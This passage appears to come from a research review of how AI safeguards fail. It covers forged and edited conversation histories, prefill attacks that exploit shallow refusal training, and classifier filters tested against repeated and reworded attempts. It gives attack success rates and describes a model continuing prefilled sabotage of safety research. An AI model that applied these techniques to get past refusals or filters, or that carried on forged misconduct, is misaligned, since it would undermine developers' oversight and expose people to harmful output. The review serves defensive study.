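If apparent compliance in the history makes a model more compliant, a refusal there might make it less so. Li and colleagues tested this on conversations that had led to harmful answers. They altered the history but kept the final request word for word, so any change in the result must come from the history.

Li and colleagues found that inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever they put it, most strongly when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening turn. Shuffling the earlier turns also lowered compliance substantially, as did cutting each turn to 30% or 50% of its length. The attack worked less well when they kept only the last two turns than when they kept only the last one. They think this is because the middle turns are noise once the opening is gone.

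The refusal result is the most informative for designing edit features because an inserted refusal leaves the rest of the story readable. Shuffling or cutting a story makes it less coherent, so a model may give a less harmful answer only because it can't tell what the user wants. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion, but is less certain. In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue from example conversations that refusals and safety warnings in the history make further refusals more likely, and their automated attacker deletes both. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that five-turn attacks on six models succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of those in which the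 model refused the first message. The model refused the first message in 29% of conversations, so the success rate in the rest must have been about 74%.

That contrast surely exaggerates the effect of the refusal. Models refuse the most blatant requests first, and those would have been harder to push through anyway. The comparison can't show whether the first refusal caused the later ones or the model would have resisted the request at every turn.

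Jordan's experiment avoids this problem, and its results are more complicated. In August 2026, Jordan tested nine commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, and each question was repeated ten times in each of several conditions. In one condition, the model first refused an extreme version of the same question. In another, it first refused an extreme question on an unrelated topic. In a third, it first answered a harmless factual question.

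An unrelated refusal lowered compliance significantly on five of the nine models, by at least 11.8 percentage points. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and by 10.7 on Opus 4.5. When the refused question was an extreme version of the one asked next, Opus 5's answer rate rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan suggests that some models can treat a modest question as reasonable by comparison with the extreme one they have just refused.

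The harmless earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. On Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Some of the apparent effect of a refusal may therefore come from having any earlier turn at all. A test that compares a history containing a refusal only with an empty history can't separate the two effects.

Asking for an opinion on institutions is also very different from asking for help with a crime. Jordan repeated the experiment on six models, using requests they had refused in public tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable. A previous refusal did not significantly increase compliance on any model, and compliance fell by 13.3 points on Opus 5. The surprising increase seems to be confined to questions where the model was hesitant to give a judgment. For requests closer to real misuse, a refusal in the history either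 helps the developer or makes little difference.

### Products that delete refused turns

An edit button lets users remove a refusal from the context, which can make the model more likely to fail on the next attempt. Suppose a model fails on a request 5% of the time with a clean history and 1% of the time after a refusal. A user who edits the message and retries from a clean history has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure in 20 attempts. If the first refusal stays in the context for all 20 attempts, and further refusals don't lower the rate any more, the chance is 18%.

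Software can remove refusals even when no user asks it to. Compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarizing it, may leave out a refusal because that part of the exchange produced no result. The model then continues a conversation in which it seems never to have objected. Developers could tell the summarizing model to record what the assistant declined and why.

Keeping every refusal in the model's context can hurt users who edit a message to correct a misunderstanding, as people often do. A nurse might ask about a lethal dose, get a refusal, and then add that she is checking a prescription. She would be worse off if the first refusal made the model less likely to accept her explanation. Jordan's nine models reacted very differently, so a company would also have to measure the effect on its own model before relying on this approach. It could instead keep the discarded turns in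 a record that the model never sees, which would at least let the company notice when a user rewords the same refused request for the twentieth time.

### Is editing the main danger?

Users can elicit unsafe answers by persuasion alone, without editing earlier turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing after a refusal. The share of safe answers fell from nearly all in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. The user's own messages generally became less harmful over the same period, so the last message alone can't explain the decline. The history also contained the model's earlier concessions, which were like those a user could forge by editing, although the model had actually made them.

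Tang and colleagues separated the two effects more directly, using 50 harmful requests and six models. Their attacker planned a series of innocent-looking questions that led towards the harmful request. This plan alone succeeded on 58% of requests, averaged over the models. Removing refusals and warnings from the model's earlier replies raised the average to 64%. Replanning the remaining questions after each reply, without editing the replies, raised it from 58% to 76%. Doing both raised it to 81%.

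On average, editing the model's replies added much less than asking better questions. But on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant of the six models, the two changes helped about equally, raising the success rate from 24% to 32% and 30%. The gap between 32% and 30% is one request out of 50. The averages come mostly from models with little resistance, so they may understate how much editing adds against a resistant one.

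Comparisons between whole attacks show a similar pattern. In Miao and colleagues' main test, forging conversations succeeded on 94.8% of requests, while the best ordinary multi-turn attack succeeded on 82.8%. Both attacks could use up to three conversations per request, but each ordinary conversation took up to five turns with the target model, while a forged one took a single call. Li and colleagues' attacker, which replaced refusals in the history with bland substitutes, beat the strongest rival they tested by 0.2 to 8.7 points, depending on the model.

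Li and colleagues also measured Llama 3 8B's internal activity along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. This activity fell from 2.35 for the original harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, and to roughly zero by the third. Most of the drop came before there was much history to manipulate, when the attacker had mainly softened the request and supplied a professional role. This fits the finding that wording accounts for much of the attack's effect.

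On this evidence, editing mostly speeds up failures that a patient user could also cause by talking. It lets users undo setbacks and make fewer calls, which matters most to someone running a script over thousands of requests. A developer who blocked all editing would still face most of these failures.

### Training against forged histories, and teaching models to doubt them

Developers could train models on forged histories that end in a refusal. Miao and colleagues recommend this and say it outperforms existing filters while keeping the model helpful, but they give no figures. The contrast between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is indirect evidence that training can block a particular kind of forgery. That protection did not extend to the word-substitution method, which worked slightly better on the newer model. A training set would therefore have to cover many kinds of false history, and it could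 usefully teach the model to judge its next answer by its likely harm, whatever it seems to have said before.

A different approach is to have the model notice that the words aren't its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They found questions that a model consistently answered the same way, then inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the opposite answer. In one version, the inserted text was a complete earlier turn.

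When asked afterwards whether any of the earlier text had come from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and raised no false alarms. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the forgery. When a complete turn was invented, it did this in 28% of cases, and in 4% it identified the forgery but went along with it anyway. The model can evidently resist a false history without detecting it, which is encouraging for training that directly targets the next answer.

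Models are less reliable at doubting an altered history when nobody prompts them to. In a separate test of 14 models, nearly all continued altered conversations without comment, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes objected on their own. Warning models about possible tampering made them detect and resist more of it, but also made them suspect genuine histories. In a test on programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. A model that did this in ordinary use would frustrate developers who edit histories for legitimate reasons and users whose histories are real.

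The clues that models use to detect inserted text are also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues found that differences in style strongly affected detection in Anthropic's models, and that imitating the target model's own writing made insertions harder to spot. Branching leaves no such clues, because the model wrote every reply that the user kept. A signed or server-held history can therefore prove that a conversation is authentic without revealing that the user discarded 40 refusals to get it.

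## Why prefilled text defeats refusals, and how far training has fixed it

Prefilling a reply prevents the model from opening with a refusal, which it can still do when a user only forges an earlier turn. In many models, safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply, so a few prefilled words can raise a request's success rate from almost zero to about half.

### A refusal depends on the first few tokens

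The standard explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who named the weakness shallow safety alignment. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer to it, with first token h₁. The probability of the answer splits into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never begins the harmful answer but always finishes one that someone else has begun. A prefill sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

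The same reasoning applies to the failure rate p. Let a be the probability that the model opens its reply without refusing, and b the probability that a reply that opens this way ends in failure. If the model never helps after opening with a refusal, p = a × b. For a user who prefills a non-refusing opening, the failure rate is b instead of p. The table gives invented figures for one model and for two ways of making it ten times safer in ordinary use.

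| | Opens without refusing (a) | Fails after such an opening (b) | Ordinary failure rate (a × b) | Failure rate with a prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Trained to refuse more reliably at the start | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| Trained to recover from a bad start | 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

A user of the original model would need about 6,900 regenerations for an even chance of a failure, but only one attempt with a prefill. A tester couldn't tell the two retrained models apart from ordinary samples, however many they drew, but one is ten times safer against a prefill.

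Real openings differ from one another, and a user can choose the worst. For any particular opening o, p is at least P(o | x) × P(failure | x, o), because replies that start with o are only some of the replies that fail. Rearranging gives a limit:

P(failure | x, o) ≤ p / P(o | x)

Prefilling an opening that the model would write by itself in 1% of its replies can raise the failure rate at most a hundredfold. The most dangerous prefills are openings the model would almost never write by itself, so ordinary sampling almost never tests them.

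### Evidence that the training is shallow

Qi and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful requests. Each model comes in a base version, which has learned only to continue text, and a chat version with safety training. Both chat versions opened about 96% of their replies with the same one or two stock refusal phrases.

They then prefilled the base models with the beginning of a refusal. Without this prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective refusal opening, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even a model with no safety training will usually continue a refusal that has been started for it, because refusals usually continue that way in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

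Researchers compared the chat and base versions of a model token by token along a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts its next words much as the base model would.

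Training explains the pattern. In one stage, the model learns to imitate replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes a reply that starts to explain a crime and then refuses. In another, developers reward the model based on replies it writes itself. If it already opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never writes a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at abandoning one.

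Prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the Llama chat model's failure rate from near zero to 42.1%. Prefilling forty tokens raised it to 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first five. The researchers took these prefills from complete harmful answers they already had. Someone who wants the answer doesn't have one to copy from, and if they can write much of it themselves, they learn less from what the model adds.

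Shallow training also helps explain why regenerating works. Random sampling occasionally picks a token that doesn't begin a refusal, and the model has had little training in returning to a refusal from there. Qi and colleagues make this argument about sampling with varied temperature and related settings. It suggests that a model trained to recover from a bad start would resist regeneration as well as prefill.

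### How open-weight models respond

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test of prefill on recent models, reported in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. They tested 50 open-weight models on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, with five variants of each of 23 types. An openly available model whose refusals had been removed wrote nearly all of them, so preparing the attack took little skill.

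They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to separate the effect of the prefill from the effect of repeated attempts. Two judge models from different developers scored every answer without seeing the prefill. An answer counted as a failure only if both judges rated it strongly and practically helpful.

Struppek and colleagues give detailed results for six large models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. With the best type of prefill and five attempts per request, Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests, GLM-4.7 to 74%, and each of the other four to over 90%. With all 115 prefills, the success rate was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and close to 100% for nearly every other model.

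Some of these models had little resistance even without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in 115 ordinary attempts, so a user could succeed on most of them just by regenerating. Prefilling made a bigger difference for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most resistant models without a prefill and among the least resistant with one. A model with a small a and a large b should show this pattern.

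The automated judges will have made some mistakes, but false alarms can't explain a rise to nearly 100%, because the judges scored the same number of ordinary answers and found far fewer failures in the more resistant models. Struppek and colleagues read some answers by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions. They didn't check whether the harmful instructions were correct, and most of the requests called for general information instead of advanced technical reasoning. A high success rate therefore shows that the refusal failed, but it is weaker evidence of how much a competent attacker would gain.

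The best type of prefill had an average success rate of 73.7% across the six models, while a generic statement of agreement averaged 19.6%. Several types worked well on one model and badly on another. A developer who tests only one simple opening could find a failure rate of 20% and miss another opening that works three or four times as often.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they failed more often. Struppek and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on training than on parameter count. This fits the shallow-alignment account, since a bigger model trained on the same kinds of examples gets no more practice at recovering.

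### Harmful reasoning before a refusal

A reasoning model's thinking gives it more text in which to notice that something is wrong. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of this reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning, as organised steps or working code, and then refused in the final answer.

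Struppek and colleagues counted these replies as failures, which is the right choice for an open-weight model because whoever runs it can read everything it generates. A company that hides the reasoning from users could reasonably count only the final answer, and would get a lower failure rate from the same model. These refusals show that some models can turn back after a long stretch of harmful text, although they do so after giving the useful part.

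GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, usually classified the request as forbidden and refused when the prefill was in its reasoning. Together, the prefills succeeded on only 25% of requests there, compared with at least 99% when they were placed in the final answer with no reasoning before it. OpenAI's training had evidently made the model much more resistant to prefills in its reasoning than in its final answer.

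Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2%, and nearly every type of prefill lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. This would limit an attacker who needed hard calculations, but many harmful requests depend mainly on facts.

A prefill tailored to GPT-OSS avoided most of that loss. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer answers and lowered the model's score on the mathematics problems by only 4.8 points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the best result from a single type of prefill from about 32% to 54.8%. A further change raised it to 83.8%, above the 75% that all the general types achieved together. Struppek and colleagues say they made little effort to optimise the GPT-OSS prefill, so these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

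Fixing only the prefill weakness in an open-weight model leaves users another way around refusals, because they can download or make a version with the refusals edited out of its parameters. With five ordinary attempts per request, such versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3% of requests, respectively. These rates are close to those achieved with all 115 prefills on the unedited models. Another model compared the answers and rated the prefilled ones better for GPT-OSS, but those from the edited versions better for both Qwen models.

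### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues also proposed the most direct remedy, which is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, something ordinary training leaves out. Each training example consisted of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In half the examples k was 0, which is an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

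They applied this to the Llama-2-7B chat model with only 256 harmful examples. They also used harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier replies, to keep it useful. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
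| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling with varied settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling with varied settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimised text added to the request, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, third set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The prefill rates fell by more than 90%. The sampling results matter just as much, because the model had no training against sampling. Lowering b lowers a × b, so training meant for prefill also protects against regeneration, which almost every product offers.

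Retraining reduced measured helpfulness only slightly. In a standard comparison, judges preferred the retrained model's answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. But the comparison contained no prefills, so it didn't test whether the model still continues a harmless prefill, or whether it now abandons fiction and security work that begins with alarming words. A developer who keeps prefill for customers would have to test those uses separately.

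The remaining 3% to 5% also understates the risk, because it covers one attempt per request and a user can try many prefills. Qi and colleagues tested one small model from 2023, using prefills of the same general kind as those in training. An attacker who knew about the training could look for kinds of prefill that it didn't cover.

Training that doesn't target prefill can also help. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* greatly reduced the success of repeated random changes to a request. It also lowered the average success rate of prefill attacks on five small models from 49.6% to 21.7%, over prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Llama3-8B still failed on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, so the other four averaged about 6%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefill.

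More recent work tries to cover a wider range of openings. *INSEP* (2026), a defence designed mainly to stop people from editing refusals out of a model's parameters, also trains against prefill. At every training step, it draws a new opening for each harmful request from a pool of 86. It uses a separate set for testing, because a model could learn to reject only the 86 phrases it was trained on. Combining the two defences makes sense for open-weight models, where a user who fails with one method can try the other.

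*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains models to respond to a prefilled request as they would without the prefill. It uses 23 prefills per request, based on the types that Struppek and colleagues catalogued. It measures robustness by how much the prefill raises the probability that the model complies. This isolates the prefill's effect, but it can make a weak model look robust. A model that already complies 80% of the time without the prefill can rise by at most 20 points, so it would seem more robust than one that rises from 1% to 30%. The absolute failure rate should therefore be reported alongside the difference.

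### Stopping later in the reply

Recovery training teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, but only over the stretch of text that the examples cover. Struppek and colleagues used general prefills to get harmful answers from GPT-OSS-120B that averaged 1,754 tokens. Examples that cover the first 100 tokens, about 75 words, give a model direct practice at stopping in only the first 6% of such an answer, and it has to generalise for the rest.

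Each harmful sentence a model writes becomes part of the context and makes another one more likely, as the rise from 42.1% to 57.0% with longer prefills suggests. If the model instead had a 10% chance of stopping at each sentence, whatever came before, it would finish a harmful answer of 30 sentences only 4% of the time, and a short prefill could not change that much. Stopping at the twentieth sentence also does little good if the dangerous detail was in the fifth, so robustness depends on the chance of stopping before the reply becomes useful.

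Another design, *ShallowDefend* (2026), is a defence for long conversations that has the model make one explicit decision. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a token that determines how the reply continues. The paper's measurements show that the safety training now affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision, and that its effect fades afterwards. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps the efficiency of an early decision without relying entirely on a fragile refusal phrase.

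That is probably right when the user controls only the request, but it's less convincing against prefill. The model still makes its decision at a known place near the start of the reply, and after that point the trained and untrained models behave alike. Someone who controls the opening of the reply may also control the assessment. The tailored prefills that worked on GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking are a reason for concern, since both models also had a reasoning stage in which to assess the request.

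*J-Anchor* (2026) restores the refusal by using an anchor that comes before any prefilled text, the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model processes text from left to right, so the prefill can't affect what it computes at that token. If the model has recognised the request as harmful by then, a record of this remains there whatever the user prefills. If the restoration runs as a separate step, the defence protects a hosted model better than an open-weight one, because people who run a model themselves can leave that step out.

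### Can a model tell that it didn't write the words?

A model might also resist a prefill by recognising that the words aren't its own. Wang and colleagues tested this with harmless preferences and found that recognition and resistance were largely unrelated. Across eight models, the correlation between how accurately a model detected inserted text and how often it resisted was 0.08.

With invented earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.5 had often returned to its usual preference without noticing the forgery. In the prefill test, the researchers wrote about the first 25 words of its answer, arguing for the option it normally rejected and stopping mid-sentence. In 28% of cases the model went along with the prefill but, when asked, correctly said that it hadn't written all of the text. In only 12% did it return to its usual preference without detecting the prefill. The model was asked only after it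 had finished answering, so it may not have worked out where the words came from until then. By that point it would already have delivered a harmful answer.

The detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers asked. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) objects to direct questions because models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected something. It instead alters a model's answer and checks whether the model reacts without being asked. The bias can't explain the main result with Opus 4.5, because the model never disowned a genuine answer in the preference test. But the objection matters for safety, since nobody in an actual attack asks the model whether it wrote the opening.

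Part of the ability seems to come from the model's own internal activity. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prefilled a Claude model's reply with an out-of-place word, "bread". When asked about it in the next turn, the model called the word an accident. The researchers then repeated the test with a pattern representing "bread" added to the model's activity at a point before the reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently comparing the word with what it had been about to say. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also finds that chat-trained models recognise and react to their own text, in tests that include Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model.

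If a model can make this comparison, training could in principle teach it to act on the result, though it would then reject legitimate prefills too. In the preference tests, resistance depended mainly on content. The odds that a model would resist were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the inserted text opposed its usual choice than when it agreed. For harmful requests, it is better to strengthen this resistance to content, since the model should stop when an answer is becoming harmful, whoever began it.

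Detection also complicates safety tests. When Wang and colleagues placed models partway through a transcript of serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 attributed the earlier turns to someone else 88% of the time. A model may do well on such a test partly because it recognises that the situation is artificial. The 88% is uncertain evidence of detection, because the model may disown any misconduct, including its own, and there were no genuine transcripts of equally bad behaviour for comparison. In another test, one clue was a hidden formatting tag that the testing software had added to the messages. Testers who use prefills need to check for such traces, since a real attacker may not leave them.

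### What recent system cards report

System cards are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. Anthropic's system cards distinguish partial-turn prefill, the ordinary kind, from full-turn prefill, which is a forged earlier turn.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes partial-turn prefill as more powerful than full-turn prefill and a significant route to misuse in earlier models. Anthropic no longer offered partial-turn prefill with Opus 4.6, so the card's scores largely exclude it. The auditing model could still use it during the tests, but Anthropic told the scoring model that the results presented no opportunity for real-world misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the measures. The scores do cover full-turn prefill, to which Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable, though less so than other models.

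Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released that June, reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill than other recent Claude models. In about 2,900 simulated investigations, it scored roughly the same on full-turn prefill as the older Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6, although it resists misuse better overall.

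These scores are average severity ratings across many kinds of scenario, on a scale that starts at 1. They are useful for ranking Claude models against one another, but they aren't failure rates, so they can't be used to calculate a user's chance of success in N attempts. They also describe the model without the filters applied to Fable 5 in public use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did report rates, but for a different kind of failure. It gave an early version of Mythos 5 the beginning of a task in which the model appeared to be sabotaging safety research, and recorded whether the model continued. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never compromised the research in the institute's tests without such a beginning.

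The institute argues that this matters even when a developer has withdrawn prefill and users can't put the model in that position. A model could drift into bad behaviour by itself, for example by misreading what a user wants, and would then have a real history of misconduct to continue. A misbehaving copy of a model could also pass its text to other copies. The institute is unsure how much its result implies about real use, since every model it tested could tell these evaluations from real work when asked to. Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour fully novel or actively dangerous.

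## How filters, attempt limits and account monitoring change the calculation

A company that hosts a model can back up the model's own refusals with a filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. This lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, because a failure by the model reaches the user only if the filter also misses it. The company can also lower N, the number of attempts a user gets, by setting a limit.

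### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose the model fails on 1 sample in 1,000 and the filter misses 1 failure in 100. Then 1 sample in 100,000 produces a harmful answer that gets past the filter. A user would need about 69,000 regenerations for an even chance of getting one, compared with 693 without the filter.

The multiplication is exact if the second number is the filter's miss rate for failures on this particular request. Developers rarely know that rate and usually have only an average over failures on many requests. The average is accurate here only if the filter misses failures on this request about as often as it misses others.

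Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 samples on each of 100 requests, and a filter catches every failure on 99 of them but misses every failure on the last. The filter's average miss rate is 1 in 100. Multiplying that by the model's failure rate predicts that 1,000 attempts at any one request have a 1% chance of getting at least one failure past the filter. The actual chance is 63% on the last request and zero on the other 99, however many attempts are made.

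The model's failures can be uneven too. If its average of 1 in 1,000 comes entirely from one request on which it fails 10% of the time, and the filter is blind to that same request, the average joint rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly as if there were no filter. Writing p for the model's failure rate on a request and m for the filter's miss rate there, the average over requests is:

average of (p × m) = (average p) × (average m) + covariance of p and m

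The covariance is positive when the model and the filter are weak on the same requests. This is plausible because companies often build filters from small models of the same family, and a disguise that gets past one may get past the other. But a request too garbled for the filter to recognize may also be too garbled for the model to answer well, which would lower the covariance. A developer has to measure the combined system to find out which effect is larger.

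*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Anthropic's filters overlap. Two of the filters were separate language models that read the conversation, and the third was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate model's scores than the two separate models' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a separate model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two separate models, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

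### Regenerating and rewording against a filter

Repeated attempts against a filter aren't independent. If the filter checks only the request and always gives the same result for it, regenerating can't get a blocked request through. A filter that checks the answer gets new text each time, but answers to the same request usually have similar content, so a filter that blocks one will tend to block the next.

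Suppose a model fails on 20% of samples and the filter misses 1% of those failures on average. In the extreme case, the misses depend entirely on how the user words the request. For one wording in 100 the filter misses every failure, and for the rest it misses none. The chance of getting a harmful answer in 500 attempts then depends on whether the user repeats one wording or tries many.

| How the user spends 500 attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
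|---|---|
| Simple formula, with every attempt independent | 63% |
| 500 samples of one random wording | 1% |
| 50 samples of each of 10 random wordings | 10% |
| One sample of each of 500 random wordings | 63% |

Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. A tester who regenerates 500 times from one wording will probably find nothing, and will learn very little about what happens when a user rewords the prompt.

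### Prompt evaluation against Best-of-N

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues showed that small random changes to a request could eventually get past most models. A month later, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reported an early test of a filter against repeated attempts. A second model read each request first and decided whether it was dangerous or an attempt to trick the main model.

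The second model votes several times. Each "yes" adds two points, each "no" subtracts one, and a positive total blocks the request, so nine "yes" votes out of 25 are enough. Voting matters because a filter with random verdicts gives a persistent user a new chance on every attempt. If the model flags a request 60% of the time, the request gets past a single check on 40% of attempts, but past 25 independent votes on only about 0.4%.

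Armstrong and colleagues tried two evaluators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five votes and the much smaller Llama 3 8B with 25.

| Requests | Number | Blocked by Claude | Blocked by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, successful in the original Best-of-N study | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered, newly successful against Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered, unsuccessful against Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
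| Altered at random, not sorted by success | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Harmful, unaltered | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Normal | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

As a filter, Llama 3 8B blocked 99.8% of the requests it had complied with as an assistant, so a model can fail to refuse a request and still classify it as dangerous. This is good evidence that, at least for this attack, failures to refuse and failures to detect don't overlap strongly.

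Armstrong and colleagues expect the filter to block a constant share of about 99.7%, making the attack roughly 500 times harder, so that 10,000 attempts would achieve what 20 achieve without the filter. But nobody wrote the test requests to get past the filter, and any that were selected were chosen for their effect on the model. An attacker who faced both the filter and the model would keep the variations that got past both, so the block rate would probably not stay constant. Llama also did slightly worse on unaltered requests, perhaps because the odd spelling of the altered ones makes them look suspicious, so an attack with normal spelling might do better.

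The method raised no false alarms in 250 normal requests, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would annoy many people on a popular service. The method also needs five or 25 extra model calls for every request.

### Later filters

Anthropic described its own filters the same month in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One filter checks requests and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Both were trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

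It also had two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer couldn't interpret it. However, an answer that gets past a filter this way may be worse. Two attacks that combined these tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

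Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they then added a cheaper filter that decides which conversations to send to the expensive one. Paid testers attacked each version, looking for a single method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

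| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system adds 3.5% as much computation as the first. One vulnerability is too few to show whether it is more robust than the two systems before it, and its true rate could even be higher than the first system's. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. Experts working outside the paid programme did find methods that got the third system to answer all the questions, but they needed a lot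 of effort and automated tools.

A developer couldn't use any of these figures as the miss rate to multiply by p. A method that answers three of the eight questions in full doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, but it would satisfy someone who wanted one of those three answers. In a separate comparison on stored attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success, since the user may already have read the useful part.

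The new design accounts for only a small part of the drop in the refusal rate from the original 0.38% to the last system's 0.05%. The researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Any filter can catch more harmful requests if its developer accepts more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block many requests it considered probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model. One benefit is that an attack that only slightly shifts the filter's boundary tends to unlock a request from this margin instead of a dangerous one.

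For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. The margin covers much of the low-risk category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and sometimes plainly benign work, such as debugging.

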